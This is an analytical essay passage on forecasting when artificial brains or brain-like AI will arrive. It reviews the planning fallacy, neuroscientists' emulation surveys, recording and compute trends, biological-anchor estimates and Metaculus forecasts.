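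### Forecasters judging their own plans

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of forecasting from their own plan while neglecting how long similar projects took. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested this in 1994 with students finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, their average estimate was only 49 days.

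The same researchers found that people tend to blame their past delays on unusual outside events, which lets them ignore those delays when they make the next forecast. Markram's explanation in 2019 fits this pattern, since he said that political, non-scientific resistance had slowed the project "considerably" but would not stop it. He was partly right, because he did lose control of the Human Brain Project. But the missing measurements would have delayed him even if other neuroscientists had supported him.

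The usual remedy is what Kahneman called the outside view, which starts from the results of similar projects. He learned its value in the 1970s while helping to write a school textbook. The team expected to finish in about two more years, but took eight. One member, an expert on curricula, had also estimated about two years before recalling that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had needed at least seven years.

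A simple outside view of a new ten-year promise would start from the six that failed. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a short record can't produce certainty:

chance of success = (0 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 12.5 per cent

The same rule gives 25 per cent for a tissue copy, which has only two settled predictions. These figures are rough because the predictions are not a random sample, but they show that the record alone can't justify near-certainty that the next prediction will fail.

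The result also depends on which projects count as similar. Markram expected his project to cost at least as much as the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990 with a 15-year plan and announced its completion two years early. By that comparison, his timetable would have seemed believable. But the genome researchers already had a way to read DNA and knew roughly how many letters there were, while Markram's team didn't know how many of the brain's details it would need, or how to measure many of them.

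There is some evidence that looking for comparable past cases improves forecasts. In forecasting tournaments run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, less than an hour of training that included this technique made forecasters 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Most of the questions closed within about a year, so it isn't clear how much the technique would improve a forecast for 2045.

Researchers' belief in their own theory is also poor evidence that the theory is wrong. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades promoting neural networks while most AI researchers favoured other methods, and he turned out to be right. Researchers who work on general intelligence expect it sooner than their colleagues do, which is unsurprising because people who think it is near have more reason to work on it.

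### Money and publicity

Critics often accuse project leaders of choosing dates to attract funding. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the Human Brain Project, told Scientific American that it might not have been funded "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". This is only his opinion, but the circumstances support it. Six projects were competing for two grants of up to €1 billion over ten years, and in an article published during the competition, Markram offered the first simulations within that period. But he had given almost the same date in 2009, so his optimism probably didn't come from the competition, though it may have helped his bid.

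Better evidence on incentives comes from construction. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten had cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that planners would have learned from honest mistakes, and concluded that promoters were deliberately underestimating costs to win approval. A similar test for brain research would compare the dates predicted in successful and unsuccessful grant applications.

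Incentives can't be the whole cause, since the students in the thesis experiment had little to gain from an early date and were still too optimistic. Bold claims also seem to attract more publicity than short deadlines do. The Atlantic's article mentions Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, who told a TED audience in 2014 that within 30 years people would learn English by swallowing a pill.

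Some scientists with nothing to promote, by contrast, predicted extremely long waits. In 1998 Torsten Wiesel, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on vision, said that understanding the brain would take "at least a century, maybe even a millennium", according to Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*.

### When experts expected too little

While brain modellers were missing their predicted dates, deep learning advanced faster than most experts had forecast. Large language models became better at solving problems than most researchers "expected they ever would", according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. For example, in 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the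 best system to solve about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it solved 50 per cent.

Forecasting from the track record would not have prevented this mistake, because past progress on those problems had been slow. A track record is a good guide only while the methods behind it stay the same. AlexNet succeeded in 2012, but a year earlier someone could have pointed to decades of disappointing neural networks and concluded that the next ones would disappoint too.

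The failures of Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project are therefore good evidence against assembling a cortex from incomplete measurements. They are much weaker evidence against a machine that learns by cortical principles, and they have almost no bearing on whether other methods could match what the cortex does. Deep learning supports part of the old argument from computing power, because more computing produced large gains in ability once researchers had a training method that could use it.

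### Building a brain and understanding one

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes gives another reason why neuroscience's slow progress may be a poor guide. He accepts that evolution may have produced mechanisms that nobody will ever fully explain, and compares them to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a computer chip in the 1990s. The circuit used just 37 logic gates to do a job that seemed to need more parts, partly by exploiting electrical side effects that a human designer would avoid. It also behaved differently on other chips of the same model.

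An engineer, however, needs only the useful result. The mechanism of the crab's stomach circuit is bewildering, but the circuit produces a rhythm, which Byrnes can program in one line of code. He thinks the same applies to the neocortex, whose function is to predict what will happen and choose actions that bring rewards. If some detail of the cortex helps it do this, there should be an understandable reason, and a programmer could get the same benefit in another way.

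Byrnes is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499, with no simple principle behind it. He draws the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a 100-neuron worm. One reader objected that "principles" changes meaning in this comparison, from the algorithms of the human brain to every physical cause in the worm's nervous system. Byrnes largely conceded this, clarifying that he thinks it is feasible to explain a particular set of abilities but not everything a nervous system evolved to do.

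The argument is a good reason to separate the algorithm copy from the tissue copy. In his reply to the reader who objected to "principles", Byrnes said he expects human-level AI before anyone can upload a mind, and that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would probably miss details that matter. The argument gives less reason to expect an algorithm copy soon. The rhythm is easy to program because engineers already know many ways to make one. They can also describe what the cortex achieves, such as learning a new cup in a minute, but the description doesn't give them a method. If they find a different method that works as well, they will have a functional match.

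Byrnes thinks researchers already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence and could turn that understanding into a working system within a few decades. Earlier forecasters also had a vague understanding and expected the rest to follow quickly. Unlike most of them, he calls his expectation a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists who know more than he does expect the work to take centuries.

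## Current forecasts and how they are made

Forecasts of an artificial brain range from the early 2030s to well into the 22nd century. Most are about a whole brain, but a tissue copy of the neocortex alone would need nearly the same measurements. Forecasters get their dates by asking experts, extending trends, estimating the brain's computing power or using their own judgement.

### What neuroscientists expect

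The main survey evidence on a tissue copy comes from Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?* In autumn 2024 they questioned 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 had abstracts at a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey counted a digital brain as an emulation only if nobody could tell it from the original by its behaviour. Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that an emulation of each species would exist. The median answers were:

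| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are approximate because participants had to choose from a list that rose in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never", so 2125 covers anything from about 2110 to 2137. Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of the memory group responded, and about a quarter of respondents didn't finish. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract many emulation enthusiasts.

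Other answers help explain why the human date is so late. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that an animal's brain could, even in theory, be emulated from a perfectly preserved specimen and recordings from other members of its species. The median answer was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive. Many neuroscientists evidently doubt that a wiring map is enough, and nobody can yet record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell.

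### Extending the trends

Jun Igarashi, who worked on the mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku, examined trends in both supercomputers and brain measurements in *The Future of Mammalian Whole-brain Simulations Estimated from Technological Trends* (2021). In a 2024 paper, he used trends in computing power, cell-type classification, wiring maps and recordings of activity to forecast a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain in about 2034, a marmoset brain in about 2044 and a human brain probably later.

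A simulation that needs all the inputs has to wait for the slowest one, which is probably recording. Asimov Press puts the best recordings at about 1,000 data points a second in the 1980s and a million now, so the rate has doubled about every four years. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a hundredfold increase in the number of neurons recorded over 25 years, which is nearly the same pace. Reading every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion data points a second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. At four years per doubling, reaching those rates would take:

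- Mouse: 4 × log<sub>2</sub>(14 billion ÷ 1 million) ≈ 55 years, or about 2081
- Human: 4 × log<sub>2</sub>(17.2 trillion ÷ 1 million) ≈ 96 years, or about 2122

Igarashi's date for the mouse is therefore plausible only if modellers can manage with recordings of a small part of the brain.

Trends in computing power can also mislead, because modellers use some of the extra power to add detail. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a 2019 simulation of 6 billion simple neurons, more than a third of the number in a human cortex. The paper predicted that supercomputers of the 2020s, about 100 times as powerful as Japan's K computer, would run realistic simulations of the whole human brain. But in 2025 Igarashi and his colleagues used one of those machines, Fugaku, to simulate a mouse cortex with about ten million much more detailed neurons.

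### A timetable that avoids the recording problem

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation and wrote the essay for Asimov Press, is more optimistic. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the late 2090s.

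To make up for the lack of recordings, Schons relies on the 2025 report's plan to predict what each neuron does from its structure and molecules. He calls this approach speculative, and his dates depend heavily on it. Small animals will provide an early test. If researchers still can't predict the activity of a fly's neurons this way by the mid-2030s, there will be little reason to believe his dates for mice and humans.

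His timetable conflicts with the survey even for the simplest animals. He expects an accurate fly or fish by about 2034, while the median neuroscientist expects a worm, with only about 300 neurons, in 2045. This may be partly because worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of the cells.

### How much computing a brain needs

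Forecasters of a functional match often start from the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate in a 2020 report for the research funder Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses:

10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike a second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second

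Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job engineers understand. Hans Moravec reached his older estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> by comparing the retina with computer-vision programs and scaling up. Physics also sets a limit, because erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> at less than 10 per cent.

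*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo written with help from Anthropic's Claude, uses a figure of 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second for a tissue copy of a human brain with five compartments per neuron. This is 14,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. About 98 per cent of those operations are for synapses, most of which are idle at any moment. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would help cut the total to between 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.

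Memory then becomes the main limit, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, even idle ones. That takes 3 to 5 petabytes by the memo's estimate, or 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most of the memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips therefore requires compressing the data further.

A machine doesn't need as much computing power as the brain to match what the brain does. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic's model Fable finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. It puts the child's brain at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a frontier model at about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> per token. Even at 100 tokens a second, the model would use a twenty-fifth as much computing power as the child's brain.

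### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's estimate to forecast when AI would transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method estimates how much computing it would take to *train* such a system, using six comparisons with biology, or anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while growing up:

10<sup>15</sup> operations a second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (about 32 years) = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

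The evolution anchor covers all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. One of the others is based on the size of the genome, and three are estimates of how much training a network about as powerful as a brain would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. Her median date was about 2050.

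Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, 38 times the lifetime anchor, and didn't match an adult human, so passing that anchor isn't enough. The method's bigger error was probably an assumption that doesn't come from biology. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, but in 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold.

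In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a lower bar, AI that can automate AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more basic objection in 2021, that brains and computers use computing power so differently that you can't infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. The record so far supports him. The method's estimate depends heavily on the quality of the algorithm, which can't be determined by measuring the brain's computing power.

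### Forecasts of an algorithm copy

Fewer people give dates for an algorithm copy. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051), but says it could come earlier or later than that.

He divides the work into understanding the brain's learning algorithms, understanding enough of its innate drives, and getting the resulting program to train properly at full size. He sees no good reason to rule out finishing the first part within five years, but says it might take a hundred.

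*Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes published in 2025, explains why he expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like design and not from language models. He also thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, because the cortex's parts are of little use until nearly all of them are in place. If so, researchers would see few signs of progress beforehand, which makes his forecast very hard to check. For example, a brain-inspired system that could still only recognise cups in 2035 would be little evidence against it. The range fairly describes his uncertainty, but it isn't based on measured progress.

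*New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers timing in terms of how different a new method would have to be from existing ones. It arranges AI methods in a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and models that reason step by step in 2024. It predicts that general AI will use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The last two gaps are seven years each, so a method that branches off from deep learning might not take long to find. But the cortex may learn by a rule quite unlike backpropagation. If so, a copy of its algorithm would branch off much earlier in the tree, and the recent gaps would be a poor guide to how long it would take to find.

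The groups building brain-inspired systems tend to describe goals rather than dates. The Thousand Brains Project's public roadmap lists abilities that Monty still lacks. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that raised $180 million in January 2026, wants to train models on far less data than today's models need. Its founders take the brain as evidence that this is possible, but they aren't trying to copy it, so if they succeed, their models might match the brain's function without copying its algorithm.

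### Whether emulation will come first

The forecasting platform Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by members of the public. In October 2025, the median answer to its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, and the displayed range ran from 2042 to 2207. Only 173 people had contributed, and most of them are unlikely to learn whether they were right.

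The 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1 per cent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. To count, an emulated person must be functioning, lasting and sane, and a rival system must match people in most or all core mental abilities. The question has no valid answer if neither exists by 2060. The 1 per cent is therefore the chance that emulation comes first if at least one arrives by then, not the chance of an emulation by 2060.

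Forecasts for other kinds of human-level AI are much earlier. In 2026, readings of the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system have ranged from late 2030 to late 2032. That question has about ten times as many forecasters as the one on emulation. To count as general, the system must also have the physical skill to assemble a complicated model car.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

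| Forecast | Method | Sense | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Expert survey | Tissue copy of one particular brain | Mouse 2065, human 2125 |
| Igarashi's 2024 paper | Trends | Tissue copy, at the level of cells | Mouse 2034, marmoset 2044, human later |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | Judgement | Tissue copy of a generic brain | Mouse 2030s, human late 2040s (possibly 2090s) |
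| Metaculus, full emulation | Platform | Tissue copy | Human 2073 |
| Byrnes | Judgement | Algorithm copy | 2031 to 2051 |
| Cotra | Computing needs | Functional match, judged by economic effects | About 2050, later revised to 2040 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Platform | Functional match | About 2030 to 2032 |

The two Metaculus rows are the most useful for separating the effect of definitions from other causes of disagreement. They use the same method and probably many similar forecasters, but changing the question from a functional match to a tissue copy shifts the forecast by about 40 years.

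Differing definitions also explain part of the spread among forecasts for tissue copies. The survey question concerned an emulation that behaves just like the brain it came from, presumably with its memories. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they wouldn't be copies of any one person. Plasticity is another source of confusion. Without it, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but couldn't form a new memory. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, most feasibility studies leave plasticity out. Schons also seems to have an emulation without it in mind, although his essay lists it among the parts that any emulation must have.

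Some people would reject all these dates for emulating a brain on ordinary computers. *Biostasis* describes a view that an emulation's parts must physically interact in the same way as a brain's, which might require special hardware.

Even when the definitions are clear, a disagreement about biology remains. Schons thinks that studying dead tissue can replace most recordings of living brains, but many of the surveyed neuroscientists doubt it. Experiments on flies and fish could answer much of this question within ten years.

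### Whether AI could bring the dates forward

AI already does much of the digital work in this field. The tracing software PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Asimov Press. Brain/MINDS's *Accelerating large-scale computational neuroscience by LLM* describes a Japanese project that will use transformers to build a "digital brain". The project runs until the 2029 financial year, and Igarashi is one of its investigators.

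The total saving depends on how much of the work is digital. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a human emulation would otherwise take 22 years, until 2048, and AI makes the digital part ten times faster. If a quarter of the work is digital, the project takes 17 years and finishes in 2043. If three-quarters is digital, it takes about seven years and finishes in 2033. Nobody has measured this share. Schons expects it to be low, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of which are slow chemistry or need skills learned at the lab bench.

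*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take at least six months, and more likely over a year. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, which nobody has built, and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers who later found they had missed an important molecule would have to start again with another brain. They would therefore want to practise on at least one whole mouse brain first.

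They would also need to learn how synapses change over hours and days. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring their molecules. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, and the neurons take months to mature, no matter how capable the AI is.

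Even so, if Byrnes is right about when superintelligence will arrive, a human emulation a year or two later could come decades before the survey's date of 2073, provided someone still wanted to pay for one. The forecasts in the table are therefore not independent of one another.

An algorithm copy should benefit more from AI, because researchers can test a proposed learning rule in a machine using only software. Showing that the cortex uses that rule still requires experiments on living animals, and better computers don't shorten the time a mouse takes to learn a task.
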